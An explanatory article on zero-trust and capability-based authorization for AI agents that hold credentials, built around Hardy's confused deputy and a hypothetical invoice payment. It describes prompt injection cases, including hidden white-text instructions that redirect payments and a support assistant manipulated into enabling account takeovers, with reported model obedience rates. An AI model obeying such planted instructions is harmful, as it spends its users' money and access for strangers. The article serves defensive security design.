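# Zero-trust and capability-based security for AI agents that hold network credentials

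## Why agents with standing credentials are a security problem

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools on a user's behalf. The tools are ordinary software, such as a mailbox search, a database query, a web browser, or a payment service. Most of them require a login, so the agent needs credentials, which are secrets or signed tokens that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission. Zero-trust security and capability-based security are two approaches to deciding which requests a computer system should honor. Both predate AI agents, but engineers now apply them to agents because an agent that holds a user's credentials can use them to do a great deal of harm while passing every access check.

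The model produces only text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes how a host program turns that text into action. The host shows the model a list of tool definitions, and the model writes a structured call, such as the name of a payment tool with an amount and an account number. The host executes the call and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing its next step. The review cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A growing share of those tools take actions.

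### How an agent comes to hold credentials

People give an agent some of its credentials directly. A user types a password into the agent's settings, or a developer pastes an API key (a long random string that a service issues to identify a customer's program) into a configuration file. Other credentials come from the user's browser. When a person logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a session cookie, which the browser sends back with every later request, so an agent using that browser is logged in wherever its user is. Still others come through OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar. OAuth lets users give a third-party application access to protected resources without sharing their own credentials (*Overlaying Governance*, 2026). The user approves a set of permissions, called scopes, and the service issues the application a token.

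According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth fits agents badly because it was designed for cases where a person is present to consent and permission passes only from one application to one server. An agent often acts long after the user has left, and it chains calls across several services within one task. When developers apply OAuth unchanged, either the agent replays the user's own token, so the service cannot distinguish the agent from the user, or the agent gets an API key far broader than any one job requires.

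The credentials that agents hold are usually standing credentials, meaning they stay valid after the task they were issued for. An API key that an agent received in January to fetch one report may still work in June, and may allow much more than fetching that report. Most standing credentials are also bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) notes that the current versions of OAuth and of MCP's own authorization scheme issue bearer tokens by default. Some developers keep the secrets in a vault or behind a proxy, where the model never sees them, but the proxy still sends a bearer token to the service.

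Hiding the token from the agent helps protect against theft. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists among its threats an attacker who copies a bearer token and replays it from somewhere else. But an attacker who can steer the agent doesn't need to steal the token. If the attacker gets the agent to request a payment, the proxy attaches the token and the service pays.

An agent also gains authority with each connection. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an essay from a security vendor, describes an agent that connects to a file system, a database, an email account and a command shell. The agent has the combined authority of all four, and every tool is available in every task, so it can run shell commands even when asked only to search the mail. Under least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs, it could only search the mail.

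Security researchers use the term "ambient authority" for permission that is present whenever a program makes a request. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user," and compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens if the right person walks up to it. Unix programs open files this way. The program gives a file name, and the operating system allows or refuses the request based on which user the program runs as. The program never chooses a credential to present. An agent's payment call works in much the same way. The model names an amount and an account, the host adds whatever token it has on file, and nothing in the call records on whose behalf it is made or which task it belongs to.

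Most everyday software runs on ambient authority, meaning that it can do whatever its user is allowed to do. In Semgrep's example, a word processor can save your document because you have permission to, and it could delete your tax returns for the same reason. People accept this risk because the word processor's code is fixed and its programmers did not write it to delete tax returns. An agent's next action, however, depends on text it has just read, some of which strangers may have written.

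### Hardy's compiler

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by the systems architect Norm Hardy, is the standard illustration of how ambient authority goes wrong. It describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Staff had set it up to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, so they gave it a "home files license," which allowed it to write files in its own directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file named (SYSX)BILL.

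The compiler also let anyone who ran it name a file to receive debugging output. One user, who had learned the name (SYSX)BILL, entered it as the output file. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, which it did, and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote Tymshare's billing records.

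Later retellings usually shorten the story by saying that the compiler has permission to write to the billing file because updating the bills is part of its job. Miller and colleagues tell it that way and remark in a footnote that the point is the same. That is mostly true, but the longer version also shows that nobody at Tymshare ever decided that the compiler should be able to write to the billing file. The compiler got that power as a by-product of a permission meant for something else, which is also how an agent with a broad OAuth scope gets most of its powers.

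Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds that none works. The compiler could refuse any output file outside the user's own directory, but people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names that begin with SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL, but that was not the only sensitive file, and somebody would have to amend the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare did add a system call that let the compiler "switch hats," choosing between its own license and the user's authority before it opened a file. Under the user's authority, the request to open (SYSX)BILL would have failed. But some applications needed more than two hats, and files were not the only things that needed protection.

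In Hardy's account, the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its license and the person running it, and no way to specify which one it was using for which purpose. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. The term now covers any program that uses its legitimate authority because someone without that authority led it to.

### Access lists, capabilities and zero trust

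Suppose Tymshare had written its permissions in a table, with a row for each party and a column for each file.

| | (SYSX)STAT | (SYSX)BILL | The user's own file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler, under its license | write | write | none |
| User who runs the compiler | none | none | write |

A system can store this table by column or by row. If it stores the table by column, each file keeps a list of who may do what to it. This is an access control list, which *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines as a list of the principals (users or other accountable parties) authorized to access an object. If the system stores the table by row, each program holds its own row as a set of capabilities. The same paper describes a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter may access the object named on it. Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced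 the term in 1966 in the design of a hypothetical operating system, according to the history chapter *Early Capability Architectures*.

The table's columns and rows contain the same facts, and Miller and colleagues complain that much of the field has therefore concluded that the two systems are equivalent. But the table doesn't show how a program makes a request. Under an access list, the program supplies a name, and the system separately looks up whether the program has permission. At Tymshare, the name came from the user and the permission came from the compiler's license, and nothing connected the two before the access check. The check could not detect the mismatch because both were valid.

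A capability both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A program can refer to a file only if it holds a capability for it, and anyone who asks another program to use a file must pass that capability with the request. In Hardy's repaired version, the operators give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the user gives it one for the debugging output file. The user has no capability for (SYSX)BILL and so cannot pass one, which means the compiler doesn't need to check the user's request against a list of forbidden names.

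Ordinary Unix systems can do something close to this. University of Texas lecture slides that share Hardy's title, *The Confused Deputy*, describe a small launcher program that opens the debugging file first and passes the compiler only the resulting file descriptor. A file descriptor is a handle to one open file, and a process cannot create a valid one by guessing. If the launcher runs with no more than the user's permissions, its attempt to open the billing file fails before the compiler is involved.

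Capabilities still leave some room for confusion. Miller and colleagues point out that a program which holds several capabilities and tries each until one works has the same problem as Hardy's compiler, so it must keep track of what each one is for. Access lists are also convenient for administrators because the owner of a file can see who may open it and remove a name, whereas copies of a capability may end up in places its issuer doesn't know about. Miller and colleagues reply that the issuer can hand out a go-between that forwards requests to the resource, and can later tell it to stop. Hardy warns that systems which added capabilities to traditional mechanisms sometimes had the drawbacks of both. Hardy had a stake in the matter, since his company had built a system on capabilities alone, but the warning is relevant to agents because nearly all the mail and payment services they use already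 rely on accounts and access lists.

Like a capability, an API key is hard to forge and works for whoever presents it. But it usually grants access to a whole account, and the name of the thing to act on (the file, the recipient, the bank account) arrives separately, from whatever text the model has been reading. The same separation of permission from target led to the loss of Tymshare's billing file. Anyone who sees a key can also copy it, whereas a program can pass on the capabilities that Miller and colleagues favor only to another program it already has a connection to.

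Zero trust comes from the defense of company networks. It checks each request against identity, context and policy, and trusts none because of its network location. The older practice was to guard the network's outer edge, so an attacker who got past it could move freely inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guideline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tells organizations to assume that an attacker is already inside, to grant only the privileges a task needs, and not to take a successful login as proof that every later request is valid. It compares the zone behind a checkpoint to an airport's boarding area, where everyone who has cleared security counts as trusted. Zero trust tries to shrink that area by moving the checks as close as possible to each resource. These checks can consider much more than the one at Tymshare did, including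 the state of the device and the requester's past behavior. A check on identity alone would not have helped there, because the program that asked for the billing file really was the compiler.

### Prompt injection

Hardy's compiler needed a user who knew the name of a file, but an agent can go wrong because of something it reads. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content such as an email, a web page or a shared document, and the model follows them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes the attacker's position this way: "The adversary controls content, not code." The attacker only has to get text in front of the model, without touching the agent's software or its tokens.

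Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that the comparison is misleading because a language model has no separate channel for data and predicts what comes next from a single run of text. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as saying "there is only ever 'next token'." Developers try to prevent attacks by training models to prioritize real instructions, marking which passages are data, and scanning for attacks. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one, and proposes treating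 the model as an "inherently confusable deputy."

How often models obey planted instructions depends heavily on the model and on the attacker's wording. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which the planted text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, the kind companies might run in bulk, attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%. One flagship, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never attempted it. Wording mattered at least as much as price. In a separate comparison on mistral-large, a crude injection worked in 3% of trials and one that blended in with the task worked in 46%. These results suggest that better models help, though they measure attempts inside a sandbox, not real losses. But an attacker can send the same email to thousands of agents and rewrite it until something works, so a low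 rate of obedience is little protection when an agent can move money. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC advises reducing both the risk and the damage, and perhaps keeping language models out of systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

Attackers are trying to hijack AI agents with hidden instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Письмо в ящике, хаос в браузере* (Antipov, 2026) describes a demonstration by Zenity Labs researchers at the Black Hat security conference that August. They showed that when a user simply asked an assistant to sort the mail, an instruction hidden in one message could make a browser agent read files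 or take over accounts. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a finding by the firm Barracuda that, by October, phishing emails were carrying a second message for the recipient's AI assistant.

Once the model follows planted text, the agent is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. As *Delegation Without Trust* puts it, "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." An attacker who can talk to the agent directly doesn't need hidden text. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* describes how attackers took over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts in 2026 by asking Meta's AI support assistant to attach their own email address to somebody else's account and then send a password reset there. The assistant had permission to do both. Another part of the system should have verified that the address belonged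 to the account, but that check never ran. A human support worker might have questioned the request. The article's larger point is that much of access control used to depend on human judgment that nobody had written into code.

Despite its scale, the Instagram attack would have been fairly easy to prevent. The attacker was the person making the request, so checking whether that person owned the account would have stopped it. Attacks are harder to prevent when the person making the request is honest.

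### The March invoice

Suppose the manager of a small firm gives an assistant access to the firm's mail, files and payment service, and asks it to pay Marlow Print's March invoice. The assistant searches the mailbox for the supplier's name and finds the $2,400 invoice, along with a message from a stranger that mentions Marlow Print and looks like a routine notice. The stranger has added, in white letters on a white background, that Marlow Print has changed banks and that the March payment must go to a new account, which is the stranger's own. The assistant could have looked up Marlow Print's real bank details in the supplier records among the firm's files, but the model takes the hidden sentence as an instruction and writes a payment call with the right amount and the wrong account number. The host attaches the payment token, which is genuine and covers payments of this size, so the payment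 service sends the money.

A very similar attack is already in circulation. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) reports that on October 22, 2026, Sublime Security observed a run of fake invoices for around $88,000, most of them addressed to financial controllers. To a human reader, they looked like ordinary invoice fraud, with invented reply chains and a discount about to expire. They also contained an instruction for email agents, written in one-pixel white type and encoded in invisible characters.

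The payment token corresponds to the compiler's license, and the stranger's account number to (SYSX)BILL. But at Tymshare the attacker was the person running the program, so it was enough to make that person supply a permission along with the file name. In this example, the manager is honest and named only a supplier and a month, never an account number. Some part of the system has to turn those into an account and an amount without letting a stranger's email determine either.

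Designers address this problem in three ways, which they often combine. Zero-trust designs verify every agent's identity and check each request against policy before a service acts on it. Capability designs give the agent a narrow permission for each task, such as a single payment of up to $2,400 to one account, instead of a credential for the whole payment service. Intent-sensitive designs make each permission depend on the user's request and on the source of every value in the call, so that an account number from a stranger's email cannot determine where a payment goes.

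## Verified identity and a check on every request

When the assistant paid the stranger in the March invoice example, nothing in the request showed the payment service whether it came from the manager or a program, or which task the payment belonged to. Zero-trust designs supply some of that information by giving each agent its own identity, separate from its user's. Most advocates of this approach want to build it from standards companies already use.

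### The case for existing standards

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products, has made this case. In February 2026, its *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents inside companies and government agencies. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a summary of a conference talk, reports that the proposal drew over 600 formal responses. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August blog post based partly on those responses, argues that organizations deploying agents are falling back on practices that identity specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate.

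The oldest of these problems is credential sharing. When people give their own passwords to agents, a service's records don't show whether the person or the agent took an action. That matters most for payments and health records, where someone may later have to prove who authorized what. Similarly, when a developer runs an agent on a laptop under the developer's own account, every command the agent runs looks like the developer's. NIST wants every agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the person or system that operates it.

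Long-lived keys are often the fastest way to get an agent working, but the post describes them sitting unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST adds that some people who deploy short-lived agents don't realize that the keys should expire with the agents.

Broad permissions are harder to fix, since a company can move to modern tokens and still grant too much access through them. NIST expects agents to make the problem worse. Agents work faster than people and pursue goals in ways nobody foresaw, so an agent with broad access might delete an entire dataset while doing another task.

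Companies can already apply much of the remedy by issuing short-lived tokens that work at one service and permit only a few operations. NIST advises starting there while standards bodies work on extensions for agents. This is also practical because mail and payment services already accept OAuth tokens, whereas a new protocol would protect nobody until those services adopted it. In comments to NIST for the Digital Chamber, a trade association, Beaudet and Rufrano also urged the agency to extend mature standards rather than replace them. They blamed many over-broad permissions on confusing authentication, which establishes who an agent is, with authorization, which determines what it may do.

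Outside AI, a NIST practice guide documents how the NCCoE and 24 collaborators used commercial technology to build zero-trust systems for remote workers and business partners. Agents will need more from such systems than those users did. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, told NIST in March that agent systems need fine-grained results from identity infrastructure that is still maturing.

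Identity checks are weakest for consumers' agents. A company can register its own agents, but it has little control over agents that customers bring. If a customer has shared a password with an agent, the company may not be able to tell the agent from a human. NIST notes that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but that this work is at an early stage.

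### Deciding whether to allow a request

Rose and colleagues divide access control among three components. They use "subject" for anyone or anything that makes a request, including applications and other non-human entities, so the scheme applies to agents without changes.

The policy enforcement point sits between the subject and the service, and every request to the service must pass through it. In the invoice example, the host program would send the assistant's payment call to an enforcement point in front of the payment service. The enforcement point holds the call and forwards the request for a decision.

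The policy engine makes that decision by combining the organization's rules with information from other systems about the device and the requester's past behavior. For the invoice, it might check that the request comes from the firm's registered assistant, that the manager has authorized the assistant to make payments, and that $2,400 is within its limit. The engine logs its decision and can revoke access later.

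The policy administrator carries out the decision. If the engine approves, the administrator generates a credential for that session and configures the enforcement point to open the connection. If the engine later withdraws its approval, the administrator signals the enforcement point to close the connection. Because the administrator creates the credential only after approval, the agent does not need to hold a standing one.

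These components often come from different vendors. The NIST post points to AuthZEN, an OpenID Foundation specification that gives enforcement points a common way to query a policy engine. With it, a company could keep its rules for agents in one place and apply them at many services.

How much protection this gives depends on the rules. If the firm allows payments only to accounts in its supplier records, the engine would refuse the stranger's account number, whatever the email contained and however the model interpreted it. That is about the best result a zero-trust design could achieve here, and it requires only a lookup. But it works only if somebody has thought of the rule, the enforcement point can read the account number and not just detect the connection, and there is a list to check against. A firm has a list of its suppliers' bank accounts, but not of everyone an assistant might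 properly email.

The guideline is also imprecise about how often the engine has to decide. It defines zero trust in terms of "per-request access decisions," yet one of its tenets grants access per session and allows the evaluation to have happened only "sometime recently." The difference may be small for an employee, but an agent can make hundreds of calls in one session, and a planted instruction that it reads halfway through can redirect all the later ones. This is a good reason to use the stricter reading for agents and check each call.

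### A token for one payment

The policy engine can use only the information it has about a request, most of which arrives in tokens. Several standards each cover part of that information.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, gives a running program an identity that it can prove cryptographically. Its companion software, SPIRE, examines the program from outside, for instance by checking which system account it runs under or which software image it started from. If the program matches a registered entry, SPIRE issues it a short-lived signed identity document and renews it automatically, so no developer has to paste in a secret. However, the identity belongs to the program and stays the same whatever text the model has just read.

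With OAuth, the firm's authorization server issues a token that represents the manager's approval. But if the assistant sent that token unchanged, the payment service could not detect that an agent was involved.

Token exchange, an OAuth extension that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 8693, lets the assistant trade that token for a more suitable one. The assistant sends the authorization server the manager's token, proof of its own identity, the name of the service it wants to call and the scope it needs. The server checks these against its policy and issues a new token. The new token names both the manager and the assistant if the exchange uses delegation, or only the manager if it uses impersonation, which the standard also permits.

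For the March invoice, the two tokens might look like this, with two later OAuth extensions supplying the last two fields.

| Field | What it records | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Who issued the token | The firm's authorization server | The firm's authorization server |
| `sub` | Whose authority is in use | The manager | The manager |
| `act` | Who is acting for that person | Absent | The assistant |
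| `aud` | Which service may accept the token | The assistant's host program | The payment service |
| `scope` | Permitted kinds of operation | Read mail, read files, make payments | Make payments |
| `exp` | When the token expires | In eight hours | In five minutes |
| `cnf` | Which key the presenter must hold | Absent | A fingerprint of the assistant's key |
| `authorization_details` | Particulars of the permitted action | Absent | One payment of $2,400 to a stated account |

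The `act` field addresses NIST's complaint about shared credentials, because the payment service can now record that the assistant acted for the manager. If the assistant passed the job to a second agent, another exchange would put the second agent in the `act` field and nest the assistant inside it, creating a delegation chain, a record of who passed authority to whom. Under RFC 8693, the earlier names in the chain are for information only, and a service must base its access decision on the current actor. The standard also does not require the new token to be narrower than the old one, so a poorly configured authorization server could issue one with all three scopes.

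The `aud` field limits which services should accept the token. Under RFC 8707, a client requesting a token names the service it intends to call, and the authorization server can then issue a token for that service alone. A compromised mail server that received the assistant's mail token could not use it to make payments.

The `cnf` field makes this a sender-constrained token, which works only for a party that holds a particular private key. The assistant can prove that it holds the key in two common ways. With mutual TLS, it does so when it opens the encrypted connection. With DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, it signs a small proof for every request, and the payment service checks the signature against the fingerprint in the token. Someone who copied the token from a log file could not use it without the key. NIST recommends DPoP against many kinds of token theft, but it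 would not have prevented the firm's $2,400 loss, because the legitimate assistant sent the payment call. A DPoP proof covers the method and address of a request but not its contents, which included the account number.

Rich Authorization Requests, the source of the last field in the table, come closest to solving the firm's problem. An ordinary scope is a short label such as "make payments." This extension lets a client request permission for an action described in a structured form. The standard's example is a payment with an amount, a payee and an account. The payment service can then refuse any call that doesn't match the description.

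The extra detail in the token helps only if the account number comes from a source the stranger cannot influence. If the assistant writes the exchange request and the model has copied the number from the stranger's email, the authorization server will sign a token for a payment to the stranger. The call will match the token, so the payment service's check will pass. The authorization server could instead take the number from the supplier records or show the details to the manager for approval, although people who see too many such requests tend to approve them without reading them.

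A payment service is usually made up of smaller services, and a request may pass through several of them. Transaction Tokens are short-lived signed tokens that carry the original caller's identity and the request's context from one internal service to the next. The last service can then check on whose behalf the request began without trusting every service in between to pass that information along accurately. NIST describes the specification as a way to keep authority from growing as humans and agents delegate it. Like the other tokens, a Transaction Token can protect the account number from later tampering but cannot correct one that was wrong at the start.

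### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to tools, has adopted some of these mechanisms. Its *Authorization* (2026), in the July 28 revision, builds on a draft of OAuth 2.1. An MCP server is the program that offers the tools, and an MCP client is the part of the host that connects to it.

A client first calls the server without a token. The server rejects the request and returns the information the client needs to find the authorization server and, ideally, the scopes the call needs. After the user logs in and approves access in a browser through the usual OAuth process, the client receives a token, which it must attach to every request it sends over HTTP.

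The strictest rules concern a token's audience, meaning the server it is intended for. A client must name the MCP server when it requests a token, and the server must reject any token intended for a different one. A server also must not pass a client's token on to another service. Without that ban, an MCP server could become another form of confused deputy by forwarding the manager's token to a bank, which might honor it without knowing that the server was using the manager's authority for its own purposes.

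The July revision also tightened the login process. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, clients must now check the issuer's name whenever it appears in an authorization response. An agent may deal with many authorization servers, and the check helps prevent a malicious one from posing as another. Clients also may not reuse one authorization server's credentials with another, according to the revision's changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

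The specification's rules only partly support least privilege. Clients should first request the scopes specified in the server's refusal. If none are specified, they should request every scope on the server's published list, which is supposed to contain only what basic functions require. When a later call needs another scope, the server refuses the call and specifies the missing scope. The client should then request a new token with that scope and all those it requested before, so that it doesn't lose permissions it needs for other operations. Clients therefore accumulate permissions by default. Unless the authorization server grants less than requested, an assistant that reads invoices on Monday and makes a payment on Tuesday will have a token on Wednesday that allows both, even if Wednesday's task is only to read.

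The specification allows, but does not require, a server to determine which scopes a call needs from that call's arguments. This could help more with the invoice, because a payment server could require an extra scope for any payment to an account that is new to it. The client would then have to go back to the authorization server and probably to the manager.

The bigger gap is between MCP's authorization rules and practice. Authorization in MCP is optional. Servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate through standard input and output don't follow these rules. They take their credentials from the local environment, where developers often leave long-lived keys. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a measurement by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, more than 40% of which exposed tools with no authentication. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth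 and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

### Open questions and competing drafts

NIST favors existing standards but does not treat the problem as solved. In its February concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when "its required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed." An administrator can list a payroll program's permissions because they are the same every month. The manager's assistant, however, might need the mail archive today and the travel budget tomorrow. A company that grants too few permissions will stop the agent from working, but granting enough for every possibility would bring back broad standing permissions.

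The paper also raises the question of how an agent might "convey the intent of its actions." If an agent attached a statement of purpose to each request for the policy engine to check, the model would write that statement after reading whatever the attacker had planted. In the invoice example, it might truthfully write that it was paying Marlow Print's March invoice while sending the money to the stranger. The paper's areas of interest include a more promising idea, which is to track where an agent's prompts and data came from and use that record in policy decisions. The engine could then at least detect that the account number came from an email.

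By November 2026, the project had not yet produced a worked example. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page uses "SI," for Super Intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI") invited comments on a rolling basis. The concept paper limits the first phase to agents within an enterprise and excludes agents from untrusted sources. The payment service in the invoice example belongs to another company, so for that company the manager's assistant is one of these excluded agents.

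Engineers at the IETF, which also standardizes OAuth, are working on more specific proposals, none of which is a finished standard. Flanagan (2026) surveyed them in December in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* Two independent proposals are both named AAuth. Dick Hardt's version has become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while the version by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White would extend OAuth. A working group on identity for programs that run across several systems is developing a draft called the AI Identity Management System. Flanagan lists intent as a function separate from identity and policy. Intent includes what the agent is trying to accomplish, for whom and within what limits.

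Better identification can also reduce users' privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what it means for the people on whose behalf agents act. The exchanged token in the invoice example identifies the manager to the payment service as the person behind the request. That is reasonable for a payment, but an agent that presented similar tokens everywhere would leave a record of its user's activity at each site it visited.

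Some companies propose a more decentralized form of identity, in which an agent carries verifiable credentials, signed statements about itself that any service can check. An agent could pair them with a decentralized identifier, a name that it proves it controls with a cryptographic key, without relying on one central registry. A firm could sign a credential stating that the assistant may make payments up to a certain amount, and a supplier with no connection to the firm's login system could verify it. SpruceID builds software for such credentials, and its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) recommends this approach to NIST. The company has also called for a demonstration that compares the approach with OAuth delegation on security, scalability and operating burden, which would be more useful than either side's assurances. Even with decentralized identity, the supplier must still decide whose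 signatures to trust.

### Eight requirements and nine standards

Many tools each cover only part of the problem, and *Delegation Without Trust* attempts to compare which parts they cover. Its test is whether an agent would still be limited to the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it, even if an attacker fully controlled its output. The paper derives eight requirements from this test and rates nine standards and token formats against them.

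| Requirement | Provided directly by | Provided in part by |
|---|---|---|
| Every step of delegation traces back to a human's grant | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Each delegation can only narrow authority | Macaroons, Biscuit | OAuth 2.1, token exchange |
| Credentials work only for their rightful holder | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP | Macaroons, Biscuit, MCP |
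| Credentials expire quickly | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP | Macaroons, Biscuit |
| Keys and secrets rotate automatically | SPIFFE | None |
| Revocation promptly reaches enforcement points | None | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE, macaroons, Biscuit |
| A tamper-evident log covers every privileged action | None | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, Biscuit, MCP |
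| Components outside the model make access decisions | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit | MCP |

No standard meets all eight requirements. The larger problem, according to the paper, is that nobody has standardized a combination of them for agents that delegate to other agents. Such a combination would produce a short-lived token at every step that has narrower permissions than the last, works only for the agent receiving it, and is checked outside the model.

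Dantuluri and Sundi based the ratings on their own reading of the specifications and invite others to dispute individual cells. They also work for VotalAI, which sells a product for governing agents, and the paper goes on to present a broker they designed that fills the gap. Some of the ratings are doubtful. In this table, MCP gets no credit for key rotation or revocation and partial credit for logging, but in another table in the same paper it gets partial credit for the first two and none for logging. The paper credits OAuth 2.1, macaroons and Biscuit with decisions outside the model, but its text describes this as a property of how a company deploys a system, which none of the standards requires. The comparison also omits Rich Authorization Requests and Transaction Tokens, the two extensions NIST recommends for finer permissions and for delegation across several services, so it probably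 understates what the OAuth family can do.

The main conclusion still holds despite these problems, because most of the standards were not designed to meet all eight requirements. DPoP, for example, meets one because it was designed to do one job. A company that wants all eight properties has to assemble them, which is much of the difficulty.

Even a perfect score would leave the invoice problem partly unsolved, because no requirement on the list covers where the account number came from. An assistant with a verified identity and a fresh, sender-constrained token for making payments could still pay the stranger, and the log would record the payment accurately. Narrower authority would limit the damage, but the mainstream identity standards score poorly on narrowing it. Only macaroons and Biscuit, two token formats from the capability tradition, guarantee that authority can shrink but never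 grow as it passes from one holder to the next.

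## Narrow permissions handed over task by task

Macaroons and Biscuit come from a tradition in which a program receives each permission along with the job that needs it. Its advocates think most access control today starts from the wrong question.

### The case for authority that comes with the task

Services usually decide whether to honor a request by checking who sent it. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues want them to ask instead, "Can you prove to me that this request is authorized?" Their *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* is an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group.

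They argue that an identity is mostly useful for finding someone to hold responsible, and that an agent can never be held responsible. It may exist for only a few seconds, nobody can punish it, and whoever started it can start another that behaves the same way. Similarly, if a car hits yours, you want to know who was driving, not just the vehicle identification number. Identities also depend on secrets such as private keys, and nobody yet knows whether an agent can keep a secret from a person who asks cleverly enough.

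The draft borrows Marc Stiegler's list of seven things people can do when they share in the physical world. They can share without delay, share only part of what they have, pass on what someone shared with them, combine things from different lenders, take things back, know whom to hold responsible, and do all this with people in other organizations. Online, someone who can't reach a file's owner often shares a password instead. The owner then can't cut off the borrower without changing the password, and the records don't show which of them used it. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation. They use the term delegation when each person's permission can be revoked separately and its use can be traced to that person.

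Delegation in this sense works even if the parties don't all know each other. If Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol and Carol to Dave, and Dave misuses the permission, Alice holds Bob responsible, Bob holds Carol responsible, and Carol holds Dave responsible. This suits the invoice example, where the payment service can identify the firm but not its assistant or any second agent the assistant brings in.

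Bucci and colleagues also oppose rules against passing on a permission. Holders can get around them by sharing a password or relaying another party's requests, and either way the log records the wrong party. They would rather make narrow delegation so easy that nobody needs a workaround.

In practice, this position is closer to NIST's than it sounds. An OAuth token that authorizes a single payment to a stated account, and works only with the assistant's key, already has most of the properties of a capability. The two camps differ more on which permissions an agent should start with. Semgrep proposes that agents request permissions for each task rather than each session. An agent asked to summarize the first quarter's reports would receive permission to read one folder for a few minutes. If a report contained an instruction to delete all files and the agent tried to follow it, the server would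 refuse because the agent has no permission to delete anything.

### Object references as permissions

The strictest version of this idea is the object-capability model, in which a program's references to other objects are its permissions. A reference is what a program uses to call an object, such as a file or a mailbox. According to Semgrep, a program can obtain one in only three ways:

- Creation: the program made the object itself.
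- Transfer: another program passed it the reference.
- Endowment: the program had the reference when it started.

Knowing an object's name doesn't give a program access to it. In Miller and colleagues' example with three objects, Alice can give Bob a reference to Carol only if Alice already has references to both Bob and Carol. Two groups of objects with no path between them can therefore never create one by passing references.

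Mark Miller, that paper's first author, did much to make this a distinct model. Programmers had used "capability" since the 1960s for several things, including table entries and copyable keys. Miller, Yee and Shapiro separated these meanings and listed the security properties of each. Semgrep credits Miller and Dean Tribble with coining "ambient authority." Agoric's *Papers* lists further work by Miller, Tribble and Shapiro on E, a programming language with the object-capability rules built in.

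In an object-capability version of the invoice task, the host program starts the assistant with two references, one to an object that searches the mail and one to an object that can pay up to $2,400 into Marlow Print's account. The model may still read a different account number in the stranger's email, but the assistant has no object that accepts an account number and sends money there. The host must find Marlow Print's real account before creating the payment object, so the protection depends on the host looking in the supplier records rather than the mail.

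Endo is an open-source project that applies these rules to JavaScript. Ordinary JavaScript libraries can use powerful functions, such as the one that makes network requests, without being given them. According to the project's description, Endo uses a tool called LavaMoat to generate a policy that lists which of these functions each outside library receives, and people can review that policy. Programmers can also split one object into several "facets." In an example from Endo's documentation, a counter has one facet that raises the count, one that lowers it and one that only reads it, and the programmer gives each client just the facet it needs. A mailbox could similarly have one facet for searching and another for sending.

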